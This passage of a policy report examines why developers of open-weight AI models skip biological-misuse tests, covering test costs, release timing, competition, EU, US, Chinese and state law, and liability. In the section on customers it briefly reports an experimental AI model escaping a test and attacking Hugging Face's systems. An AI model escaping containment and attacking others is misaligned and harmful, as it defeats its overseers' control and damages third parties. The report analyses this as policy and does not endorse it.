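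The reasons companies give for skipping tests are mostly about risk and method, while the reasons observers infer are mostly about money, time and competition. Companies have little incentive to admit that they put a launch date ahead of a safety test, so their silence is weak evidence that they didn't. But identifying a pressure that would discourage testing doesn't show that it did so in a particular case.

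### The price of a test

The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues cost $1.9 million and took a four-person team more than a year, according to METR. Other published costs range from under $100 to several million dollars.

| What the money paid for | Reported cost |
|---|---|
| Computing to retrain AISI's largest filtered protein model on the removed data | $47 to $79 |
| One run of a software benchmark for AI agents | Several hundred dollars to over $2,200 |
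| Creating the Virology Capabilities Test | About $400,000 |
| The laboratory trial | $1.9 million |
| Creating LAB-Bench, a benchmark of biology research skills | $2.9 million |

A developer that uses an existing benchmark does not pay to create it. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* estimates that creating a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, well below METR's figure for LAB-Bench, and that running it on a new model costs a fraction of that. The software figures in the table come from *EarlyEval* (2026) and are only a rough guide to the cost of biology tests. They cover a single run, and a developer may need dozens while it adjusts a model. Thirty runs at $2,200 would cost $66,000.

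Running one long-document benchmark on GPT-4 cost $5,000. *The Price of Progress* (2025) argues that many academic and independent groups cannot afford testing at such prices.

Specialists' time can cost more than computing. In a hypothetical example, ten biologists who red-team a model for two 40-hour weeks at $150 an hour would cost $120,000. Expert marking is also slow and expensive, so in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied automatic marking of models' answers and laboratory protocols.

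The cost of a worst-case test on a large language model is less certain. OpenAI assumed a computing budget of at least a million dollars for gpt-oss, but a developer could learn a lot for much less by only removing refusals and adding web browsing.

These sums are too small to explain why a leading company would skip every test. If a model costs $200 million to train, even the laboratory trial would add less than 1%, and a benchmark run would add almost nothing. Developers could also share a trial. METR says most of the cost is fixed, so adding another model is straightforward once the organisers have recruited participants. It suggests that companies pool contributions or that government institutes run the trials.

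Cost is a more convincing explanation for why small teams skip tests. Curtis and colleagues point out that GEMME, one of the most effective tools for predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, can be trained on a typical laptop in minutes. Almost any serious test would cost more than training such a model.

### The time before a release

METR says companies usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release. Four new leading models came out while its laboratory trial was under way. The recent assessment of a closed OpenAI model shows in more detail how long outside testing takes.

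SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the dates in the table below. Moonshot put Kimi K3 online on July 16, 2026, although some reports say July 17. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) confirms that the company published the weights on July 27, the date on Kimi's countdown page. The last column applies SecureBio's timetable to K3, assuming testing began on launch day.

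| Stage | GPT-6.2 Astra | Days after access | Hypothetical date for Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio gets access | October 26 | 0 | July 16 |
| Preliminary findings | October 30 | 4 | July 20 |
| OpenAI supplies updated versions | November 6 | 11 | July 27, when the weights came out |
| Final report | November 13 | 18 | August 3 |
| Public release | November 17 | 22 | August 7 |

On this timetable, the preliminary findings on K3 would have arrived a week before the weights were public and the final report a week after. Early findings can be useful. SecureBio found that, with OpenAI's external biology filter off, GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1% of requests to help evade screening of DNA orders, whereas earlier models had refused all of them. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request.

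For an open-weight model, the capability scores would matter more than this correction. SecureBio also tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards, and it scored 69.8% on the screening task. It is unclear how many of the capability scores were ready after four days.

The comparison has other limits. The 18 days included time spent waiting for the updated versions and testing them. A tester of an open-weight model could skip the work on external filters, but retraining the model for a worst-case test would take extra time. OpenAI had also worked with SecureBio before, while a new partner would first have to agree on access and confidentiality.

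Moonshot had K3 before the public did, so testing could have started before the 11 days between the two announcements. These dates therefore don't show whether Moonshot lacked time to test K3, or whether it tested the model privately. They do suggest that 11 days is enough for a useful first round of outside tests, since SecureBio had less time with GPT-5.5.

METR's solution to the shortage of time is to run laboratory trials about twice a year and rely on benchmarks for models released in between. If a trial reveals a danger, the developer tightens the safeguards on models already in use. METR accepts that this works only when a release is at least partly reversible, which rules out most open-weight models. Their developers would need to finish the important tests before publishing the weights, or withhold them while users try a hosted version, as in the staged releases that Casper and colleagues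 describe.

### Rivals and customers

A few weeks can matter in the competition among open-weight developers. According to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and K2.6 each became the leading open-weight model on an index of general ability before Z.ai's GLM-5.2 overtook them in June 2026. GLM-5.2 had led for about a month when Moonshot launched K3. Three days later, Alibaba, an investor in Moonshot, presented an early version of a rival model and promised to publish its weights.

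If a lead lasts only a month, an 18-day delay would use up more than half of it. The public gets most of the benefit of waiting, while the company alone bears the disadvantage unless the law makes its rivals wait too. A company may also worry about its liability if it finds a danger and releases the model anyway. These pressures are real, but their effect on testing is inferred from the timing of launches, and no company named here has said that competition made it skip a biology test. Moonshot reduced K3.1 Pro's hacking skill despite the same competition.

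Customers seem to care more about price and performance than about safety reports. Hall, in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, cites a Mozilla report on OpenRouter, a marketplace where businesses can choose among many models. Seven of its ten most-used models in August 2026 were Chinese and open-weight. The ranking is based on the amount of text processed, so it may favour cheap models used for bulk work.

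Safeguards can drive customers away. Hall describes how Hugging Face investigated an attack on its systems by an experimental OpenAI model that had escaped from a test. Commercial American models refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so the company used a Chinese open-weight model instead. A developer might conclude that safety work makes a product harder to sell.

That would be a reason to avoid excessive refusals, but a capability test does not make a model refuse anything. Customers would notice a difference only if the developer changed or withheld the model because of a bad result. Large customers could also give developers a reason to test by asking for results before they buy. There is little sign that they do this now, since Chae and colleagues found almost no link between a model's popularity and the safety information in its model card.

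### Paying for tests of a free model

Anyone can use open weights without paying the developer, which makes it harder to recover the cost of testing. Moonshot's 2025 licence for Kimi K2 added only one condition to a standard free licence, according to *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026). Companies with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, had to display the model's name, but they did not have to share any of that revenue.

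Developers that release their weights for free can still earn income, however. Moonshot sells subscriptions to its hosted service. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that the company stopped accepting new subscribers three days after launching K3 because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Publishing the weights lets other companies serve people whom Moonshot cannot, which spreads the model and may attract customers later. A business like this can treat testing as a launch cost.

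Universities and non-profits may have no such income. SecureBio asks certain for-profit companies to cover the cost of an assessment, so a developer with no budget is not automatically excluded. It discloses these arrangements, never makes payment depend on the result, and accepts no funding for its other work. However, SecureBio is a small non-profit and could not assess every model on Hugging Face.

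### Scarce testers and private questions

METR considers finding skilled people a greater obstacle to laboratory trials than finding money. Organisers have to design safe tasks, obtain ethical approval, recruit participants and search hundreds of pages of conversations for bad advice. Trials of expert teams would be even harder, because experts are difficult to recruit and success at novel research is difficult to define.

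NTI (2026), a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, says evaluators in China, the European Union, Britain and the United States are developing their methods separately and sharing little technical information. They may therefore duplicate each other's work and produce results that nobody can compare.

A shortage of experts is a good reason not to require a laboratory trial for every release, but it doesn't justify skipping a benchmark that experts have already written and a computer can mark. SecureBio suggests studying the conversations from a few good trials to learn which benchmark results correlate with real help in the laboratory. Evaluators could then use those benchmarks to estimate cheaply how much later models would help, although nobody has yet established such a correlation.

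Some of the most relevant test questions are private because a model might learn public answers in training and score too highly, and because the questions themselves might help an attacker. This secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether the test is any good. The show notes for *Beyond Kimi K3* (2026), a podcast from Tsinghua CISS, a security-studies centre in Beijing, list a discussion of the "worrying turn toward closed benchmarks".

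The owner of a test can run it on a hosted copy of a developer's model and return the scores, so the developer doesn't need to see the questions. To guard against errors or bias, SecureBio suggests letting trusted auditors inspect the private questions and reproduce the results. The developer would still have to trust the tester with an unreleased model.

### Results that might help attackers

A published report that identifies a dangerous skill could tell an attacker which model to use. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* tries to manage this problem by sorting information according to who should see it:

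- **The public** can see the research question, the general method, overall findings and the study's limitations. In most cases the report should also name the model and give a harmless example of a task.
- **Trusted experts and government agencies** can see detailed descriptions of the threat, in-depth methods and, in general terms, how testers made the model more capable.
- **The developer and others directly responsible for safety** can see specific weaknesses, private questions and any data used to improve the model's performance on a biology test.

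The Frontier Model Forum allows for exceptions to disclosure. For example, a tester might withhold a model's name if a test shows that the model could significantly increase biological risk, unless the model is already public. Experts disagreed about how much to reveal about methods for making models more capable. Some argued that a developer who claims a model lacks a dangerous ability should publish more than usual, because the details are less hazardous and outsiders need them to check the claim.

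The brief recommends keeping a specific weakness private until the developer has fixed it, or for a set time such as 12 months. This suits a closed model, but downloaded copies of an open-weight model would still have the weakness a year later, so finding and fixing it before release is safer.

Fear of helping attackers does not justify skipping the test, because a company with that concern can publish only a short report. Even under the Forum's cautious scheme, a company can normally say that it tested the model, describe the method in general terms and publish its overall conclusion.

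### University laboratories

Testing is especially rare among specialised biological models, many of which come from academic groups. Epoch AI found reported risk-related evaluations for 2.3% of the 1,196 models in its larger collection, or about 28 models. Leading language models accounted for 68% of those, which leaves only about nine specialised biological models.

Curtis and colleagues explain that a standard test would be difficult to write because the tools do different things. RFdiffusion produces the backbone of a protein, ProteinMPNN proposes a sequence that would fold into a given shape, and AlphaFold2 predicts a shape from a sequence. A test designed for one would not work on the others. Curtis and colleagues also found no example in which developers had decided in advance what result would require action. No one had confirmed a dangerous prediction in a laboratory either. Doing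 so would be expensive and might create the hazard that testing was meant to prevent.

Researchers may also distrust the reasons for testing. Most of the survey's respondents did not find the safety justifications for restricting past protein-design tools credible. Some suspected that companies such as Google DeepMind had used biosecurity as an excuse to protect commercial interests. More than half were confident they could judge the risks of their own work, which may make a formal test seem unnecessary. However, their confidence does not show that their judgements are right, and none of the respondents described a test that could check them.

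Several remedies would reduce the burden on small groups. Curtis and colleagues want government agencies to provide ready-made tests and expert advice before a project starts, and funders to favour applicants who use them. They also argue that testing every model would be impractical and unnecessary. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024), in its response to the same consultation, recommends scrutiny for models with capabilities of concern, based on what developers say their models can do. Under this approach, a group whose model predicts crop yields would not have to test it.

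Some groups would also need help if a test showed that their model should not be fully public. They would have to host the model and check who uses it, and Curtis and colleagues warn that a small laboratory without the facilities may have to withhold it from everyone. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) asks funders to offer free or cheap hosting to developers who control access appropriately. This would remove one reason to skip testing.

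### Chinese companies and Western testers

Many of the best-known independent biology tests come from American and British organisations, which can be difficult for a Chinese company to work with. According to Lawfare, a legal news site, US export rules can apply when an evaluator shares controlled biological information with a foreigner, even inside the United States. If an American tester sends such results to a British colleague in California, that counts as an export to Britain. An American organisation sending detailed findings to Moonshot or Alibaba would face at least the same obstacle.

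International arrangements have offered limited help so far. A report summarised by the newsletter AI Safety in China says that only a small group of countries takes part in cross-border safety evaluations. The report calls for shared tools and testing platforms under the United Nations.

Chinese companies can test their models despite poor access to Western testers. They can run public benchmarks themselves or use Chinese evaluators, including the government institute CAICT. The British and American institutes also tested Kimi K3's hacking skills before its weights came out, so political distance does not always prevent Western testing. Sharing overall scores should reveal much less than sharing a full set of dangerous questions and answers, although a tester would need legal advice on what it could disclose.

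NTI and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, have formed a working group of evaluators from China, the European Union, Britain and the United States, with technical advice from SecureBio. NTI says the group will develop common terms and a minimum standard for reporting results. This could help Chinese evaluators produce results that foreign governments accept. That might be more practical than sending every model to an American laboratory.

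### Safety as the user's responsibility

Some companies leave much of the safety work to whoever builds a product with the model, as NVIDIA does in its model card for Kimi K3. A sensible argument for this is that the developer of a general model cannot foresee every use, and a hospital, for example, needs different safeguards from a games company.

Agents strengthen the argument. Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, told Hall that safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model, including what an agent has permission to do. He also co-wrote Casper and colleagues' paper, which calls for developers to test altered versions of their models. The two views are compatible because a business can control its own product, but only the developer can decide whether to publish the weights.

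Leaving testing and safeguards to users does not prevent deliberate misuse. A company that builds a medical assistant has reasons to add a filter, but someone who wants to make a weapon will not add one. Honest businesses also need to know what the model can do before they can choose suitable safeguards, and having thousands of them repeat a test that the developer could run once is wasteful.

### Matching tests to the risk

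Much of the objection to cost assumes that every model would need every test. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues propose a way to avoid this in *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations*, published in *Science* in February 2026. They take the principle of proportionality from EU law, under which a regulator may require an evaluation only if it meets three conditions:

- **Suitable.** The test has to provide useful information about the risk. It should be realistic, sensitive to differences between models, specific to the danger and scientifically sound.
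- **Necessary.** No other test should be at least as informative and less of a burden.
- **Balanced.** The burden should not clearly outweigh the value of the information.

Evaluators would start with cheap tests and move to harder ones only if the results were worrying or unclear. In Mougan and colleagues' hacking example, the cheapest of three benchmarks tells the model which code contains a flaw. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to succeed in a real attack, so only models that pass need a more realistic and expensive test.

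A similar sequence for biology might begin with a question benchmark, followed by agent tasks and then worst-case retraining. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers run a $2,000 screening test on each of 100 models and a $50,000 full assessment on ten of them. The total would be $700,000, compared with $5 million for fully assessing all 100. For open weights, even the screening test should use a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests.

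The savings would go mainly to developers of weaker models. METR says that AI models now outperform experts on most biology benchmarks, so these benchmarks can no longer rule out danger in the strongest models. A leading open-weight model such as Kimi K3 would probably go straight to the harder tests. SecureBio says that wrongly clearing a dangerous model is far worse than raising a false alarm.

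The proposal can also be used to judge complaints about time and money. Mougan and colleagues would consider the developer's size, its release strategy and how far it caused its own difficulties. A company that announces a release date before arranging any tests would have a weak case for skipping them for lack of time. A university group without safety staff would have a better case for a lighter test.

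Mougan and colleagues describe measuring a test's value, and comparing it with the burden of testing, as open research problems. The most difficult case would be a small group whose model was trained on unusually dangerous data, because the risk warrants a thorough test but the group has limited resources. A government or funder could resolve this by paying an outside evaluator to do the testing.

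## Legal duties, voluntary pledges and legal reasons for skipping tests

Few developers of open-weight models have a legal duty to test them for biological misuse. The European Union imposes such a duty on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, open or closed. California makes the largest companies publish how they assess catastrophic risks. The US government's review is voluntary and reportedly leaves out open-weight models. China's rules mainly concern the content of a model's answers.

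### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models cover models that can competently do a wide range of tasks. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ computing operations and it can generate language, images or video. Developers of these models must keep technical documentation, including the results of any evaluations, and give it to regulators on request.

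The European Commission's *Article 53* exempts developers from this paperwork if they publish the weights, the architecture and information on use under a free and open-source licence. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption makes little difference to biosecurity because developers of ordinary general-purpose models have no duty to run biology tests on them.

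The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", meaning that their capabilities match those of the most advanced models and could seriously affect public health, safety or society. The act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses this risk. *Article 55*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires developers of these models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and to reduce any systemic risks.

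A common estimate of training operations is six times the number of parameters used per token, multiplied by the number of training tokens. DeepSeek-V3, R1's base model, uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold, although R1 was among the strongest open-weight models of early 2025. The Commission can designate such a model as a systemic risk on its own initiative, but until it does, the developer has no duty to test.

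The threshold may also cover too many models. The experts who chaired the drafting of the safety rules assumed that they would apply to only five to 15 companies, and warned that hundreds of models could pass 10²⁵ operations within a few years. The developer of a model above the threshold can argue that the model lacks the most advanced capabilities, but the duties apply unless the Commission agrees.

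### What the Code of Practice adds

Article 55 does not mention biology. The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document published in 2025. Developers can show that they comply with the act by following the Code, or convince the Commission that they comply in some other way. According to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk is one of four risks that signatories must always assess.

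According to Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories must complete a full risk assessment before placing a model on the EU market. They must also finalise their safety framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. Offering a model as a hosted service counts as placing it on the market, so a company that offers a model online in Europe before publishing its weights, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3, would have to finish the assessment before the online launch.

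The Code comes close to requiring a worst-case test. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports that the Code requires test methods to match the abilities of likely misusers, with fine-tuning as one example. For an open-weight model, testing whether the published version refuses harmful requests would hardly be enough. However, each signatory sets its own thresholds for acceptable risk.

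The Commission's first list of signatories, published in August 2025, included Google, OpenAI and Mistral, but not Meta or any Chinese company. Refusing to sign doesn't remove the duties in Article 55. A company that left biology out of its assessment would have to persuade the Commission that its approach was still adequate.

### Foreign developers, altered copies and biological models

The European Commission applies these rules to every developer that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. Making a model available for download counts as placing it on the market. The definition of "provider" in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 101* covers public bodies and models released free of charge. Universities and Chinese companies can therefore have the same duty as an American company that sells access to its model.

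People who modify someone else's model rarely have a legal duty to test it. Under the Commission's guidelines, they become providers only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model just above the systemic-risk threshold, that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The retraining attacks described earlier needed a tiny fraction of this. A biology company could therefore retrain an open-weight model extensively and publish a more dangerous version without becoming responsible for testing it. The original developer's worst-case test is often the only one the law can require.

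Most biological models probably fall outside these rules. According to inno3, a French open-source consultancy, a model limited to narrow tasks is not general-purpose, however much computation its training took. Training the largest version of Evo 2, with 40 billion parameters, took roughly 2 × 10²⁴ operations, about 20 times the guideline figure for a general-purpose model. But Evo 2 generates DNA rather than language, images or video.

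### Fines and enforcement

The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies can be fined for negligent as well as deliberate breaches, and for failing to give the Commission access to a model for evaluation. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2, 2025, such as Meta's Llama 4, have until August 2027 to comply.

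The Commission can also order a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes talks with companies as the first choice and these powers as a fallback. If a model's weights are open, an order issued after months of talks would come too late to stop people from downloading them.

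The Commission's AI Office has begun enforcement by sending developers formal requests for information on August 24, with additional questions on Article 55 for those whose models pose systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office has limited capacity: Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) put its evaluation unit at 36 people, while the chairs of the Code's safety chapter had wanted an AI safety unit of 100. Fines may also be hard to collect from a foreign developer that gives its model away and has no European office or income.

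### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026 and has no exemption for open weights. It covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model covered by the law, they must publish a summary of their assessments and state to what extent outside evaluators took part.

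Catastrophic risks under SB 53 include expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law does not prescribe a biology test or forbid a release after a bad result, but a company violates it by skipping a test promised in its framework. California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

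SB 53 also defines marginal risk more strictly than many developers do. It excludes information that is publicly available in a similar form only if the source is not a foundation model, the law's term for a broadly trained AI model. A developer therefore cannot dismiss a danger merely because a rival's open-weight model already gives the same help. OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 would count for little under this definition.

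New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and since amended to resemble California's law, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It has the same computing and revenue thresholds as California's law, and fines rise to $3 million for repeated violations. The legislature originally voted to forbid the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which would have been much closer to a compulsory safety test. Both state laws could still lose force, because a bipartisan draft bill in Congress would temporarily override some state AI laws, as the law firm Pillsbury reported in June 2026.

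OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the subject of the best-documented worst-case test of an open-weight model, falls below both the European and the American thresholds. Its training took 2.1 million hours of H100 processor time. Each H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so even at full speed the total would be less than 8 × 10²⁴ operations. If OpenAI released the same model today, the worst-case test would still be voluntary unless the Commission designated the model as a systemic risk.

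### Federal policy in the United States

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report safety test results for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Evo 2 exceeded the lower threshold. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, and Arc Institute released Evo 2 the following month (Özcan et al.).

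Trump's order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, set up a voluntary review based entirely on hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models are "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing such a model to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise a compulsory licence or clearance for releasing a model. A model that was dangerous in biology but ordinary at hacking would not qualify for this review, whether its weights were open or closed.

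Officials finished the detailed framework at the start of August. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) also describes it as a test of hacking capabilities. The White House did not publish the text, which was still secret on September 10, according to CBS News (2026). Accounts of its contents therefore rely on people who have seen or heard about it.

In the Wall Street Journal article *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, Ramkumar (2026) reported that the review covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking skills. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, cite three unnamed people who also said that open-weight models were exempt. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, describes the exemption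 as one for American companies. The difference between these descriptions doesn't affect Chinese developers in practice, because a review limited to closed American models would exclude them anyway.

### The campaign behind the exemption

MacCarthy traces the exemption partly to a campaign by the newly formed Little Tech Association and the chipmaker Nvidia, which also publishes open-weight models. They were responding to a separate suggestion by some officials to impose export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models, in retaliation for alleged distillation (training a model on the answers of another company's model). The campaigners defended open models as a source of competition and a cheap basis for new products.

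MacCarthy agrees that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but argues that this is no reason to excuse them from a safety review. The distinction is sound, because a ban removes the benefits of every open-weight model, while a review delays a few and blocks only those that fail. MacCarthy is more tentative about the campaign's influence, and the White House has not published its reasons for the exemption.

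Smaller companies may have had little say in the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) describes a letter in which more than 25 organisations from the political left and right asked the White House to publish it. Officials had previewed the framework to selected technology companies and mostly left out smaller and open-source developers. These developers cannot check the exact terms of their exemption, including whether it still applies to a company that offers a hosted version of a model before publishing the weights.

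### Three proposals in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had made three stronger proposals, but none had become law. The news site Transformer compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, while leaving stronger state laws in place.

| Proposal | Distinctive provisions | Likely effect on an open-weight developer that it covered |
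|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | No binding federal safety standards | The government could stop a release, but the developer would have no fixed standard to meet beforehand |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before an advanced model is released | The developer could not publish the weights without approval |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies; liability for models' unintended actions against third parties | Evaluators could examine the model before the weights were public |

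The MONITOR Act fits open weights best because the government would decide while it could still prevent the release. The SAFE AI draft's liability rule might not help much with biological weapons, since it applies to unintended actions, and an attacker who asks a model for help and gets it has not caused one. Most of the draft's measures would also not take effect for 18 months.

### Export controls

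The US government has acted faster through export law than through legislation, but only against closed models. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. According to Lawfare, this was the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model rather than to chips. Anthropic could not check users' nationalities in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Within days, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 under a licence that allows almost any use.

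The order worked because Anthropic still held the weights. Such an order is harder to apply to open weights, partly because US export rules have long excluded much information and software that is already public. An earlier rule, announced in January 2025, would have controlled the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It left out open weights, and the Commerce Department abandoned it before enforcement began.

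A Just Security article argues that people would get around controls on open models, and that the controls would slow innovation and reduce American influence. It recommends assessing each model's risks and choosing a suitable form of release instead. Khawam sees a role for export controls at the right chokepoints. MacCarthy thinks a ban on a specific dangerous model could apply to hosting sites such as Hugging Face and the large cloud companies. Such a ban could make the model much harder for ordinary users to get and run, especially if it needs a rack of expensive processors. It would be less effective against a small biological model that runs on a laptop.

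Export controls restrict who can receive a model but do not require anyone to test it. A government would need test results to know which models to control.

### China's rules and the debate over open weights

China's main rules for generative AI, the Interim Measures of 2023, apply to both open and closed models. Özcan and colleagues find that the measures focus on content control, intellectual property and users' rights, with less emphasis on testing for unexpected capabilities. The measures govern services offered to the public in mainland China and exclude research that provides no such service. They therefore apply more clearly to a Chinese company's chatbot than to model weights the company publishes for people abroad.

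Chinese companies that run public chatbots already submit them to security assessments, and the government could use this system to require biology tests. The assessments largely measure whether a model avoids forbidden content and refuses certain questions, which suits a chatbot under the company's control better than published weights. China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a policy document from September 2025, recognises the risk that AI could spread knowledge of biological weapons, but it has no legal force.

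The Chinese government may become stricter as the models improve. Shen (2026), writing in the South China Morning Post in July, described a conflict between the security risks of open weights and their importance to China's technological competition with the United States. Mark Witzke, who studies technology policy at the University of California San Diego, told Shen that China might decide that such models are too dangerous to release openly as they approach the biological and cyber risks of the leading closed ones. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights less than three weeks after the article appeared.

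### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and four joined later. They promised to assess severe risks before releasing a model, to define the level of risk they would find intolerable, and not to release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. They also promised to publish their safety frameworks by the Paris summit in February 2025, but there is no penalty for breaking any of these promises.

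The signatories include several developers of open-weight models: Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Zhipu (now Z.ai). MiniMax and Nvidia joined later. Three of the most important suppliers, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, did not sign.

Signing a pledge is weak evidence that a company tests its models, because compliance has been uneven. OpenAI published a framework and tested gpt-oss against it. Meta published one in time for the Paris summit, but Özcan and colleagues found no public assessment of Llama 4 against it when Meta released the weights two months later. Meta's later report on Code World Model was a clear improvement. As of July 2025, Özcan and colleagues had found no further capability testing by Mistral, only a scheme for moderating inputs. Z.ai still had no published framework for GLM-5.2 in 2026, more than a year after the deadline it had accepted.

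Alibaba, DeepSeek and 15 other companies joined a separate Chinese pledge in December 2024, which included a promise to carry out red-team tests. The published record described earlier contains no sign that the pledge led to regular public results on biology.

### The pledge by protein designers

In March 2024 more than 90 scientists published voluntary commitments on AI for protein design, and others signed later. The signatories promised to avoid research likely to cause overall harm and to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences.

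The purchasing promise is easy to follow and check because a laboratory either uses such a supplier or doesn't. It also applies at the stage where a digital design becomes a physical object. But it binds only signatories, and anyone else who downloads their models can order DNA from other suppliers. The pledge doesn't set a standard test for new models or specify what test result would require developers to keep the weights private. The Rosetta Commons survey later that year found no sign of such tests.

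### The absence of a duty

Most open-weight developers have no legal duty to run a biosecurity test before release. Their models may be too small to meet the European and state thresholds, or their revenue may be too low for the state laws to apply. This is the best-documented legal reason for skipping tests, since anyone can confirm it by reading the laws.

The lack of a legal duty may not explain what companies do. OpenAI and Meta tested gpt-oss and Code World Model without an obvious legal obligation, while Z.ai did not keep a public promise. The law leaves the choice to developers, who decide based on their own policies and the costs and competition discussed in the previous section.

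### Knowledge and liability

A company might also avoid testing because a bad result could be used against it in court. For example, a developer's own test might show that a model can help a novice make a pathogen. If the developer published the weights anyway and someone later used the model in an attack, victims suing under ordinary negligence law would usually have to show that the harm was foreseeable and that the developer failed to take reasonable care. The test result would be strong evidence for their case, and it would not exist if the developer had never run the test.

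No open-weight developer appears to have given liability as its reason for skipping tests, and few would admit it, so this explanation remains conjecture. SecureBio's proposal to limit the liability of developers that submit to testing offers some indirect support, because it would make little sense if evaluators thought liability had no influence.

Skipping a test to avoid legal liability is risky, because courts can find a company negligent for failing to discover a danger that a reasonable company would have discovered. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US court held the owners of two tugboats liable for cargo lost in a storm because the boats had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tugs carried such radios at the time, but the court held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Biology benchmarks are cheap to run and OpenAI has published a method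 for worst-case tests, so a leading developer would find it hard to argue that it could not have known about a danger these tests would have revealed.

Not knowing a model's risks is even less of a defense under European law. The AI Act allows fines for negligence, and a company whose model is above the threshold breaches Article 55 if it doesn't evaluate the model. A revised EU directive on defective products, which member states must apply from December 9, 2026, covers software and does not require victims to prove negligence. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which may protect a university more than a company that earns money from a hosted version.

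In any country, victims would also have to prove that the attacker used the developer's model, that the model made a difference, and that the attacker's own crime did not relieve the developer of responsibility. This becomes harder to prove as more open-weight models with similar capabilities become available. A developer could therefore reasonably think its liability was small whether or not it tested.

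The evidence of pressure to test is better for closed developers. Ramkumar reports that industry executives have said it would be risky to bypass the voluntary US review, particularly if safety concerns emerged afterwards. The exemption removes that pressure from open-weight developers.

### Hazardous test material

The law does limit some testing. Laws and treaties prevent evaluators from asking volunteers to make an actual weapon, and US export rules can restrict the sharing of controlled biological information with foreign nationals. A company with international staff might need legal advice before letting all of them see detailed answers from a model that does not refuse requests.

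These limits affect how developers design a test much more than whether they run one. WMDP uses related, less sensitive questions in place of dangerous ones, and it was checked against US export rules before publication. Meta's protocols for low-risk organisms served the same purpose. No developer discussed here has said that the law stopped it from running such a test.

| Legal reason for not testing | What is documented | What is conjecture |
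|---|---|---|
| No duty applies | The thresholds and exemptions in the laws | That developers would test if the law required it |
| A bad result could create liability | Negligence law gives weight to what a company knew | That fear of this has stopped a biosecurity test |
| Test material carries legal risk | Bans on weapons work; export rules on some information | That these rules prevent tests with safe substitutes |

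### One model, three developers

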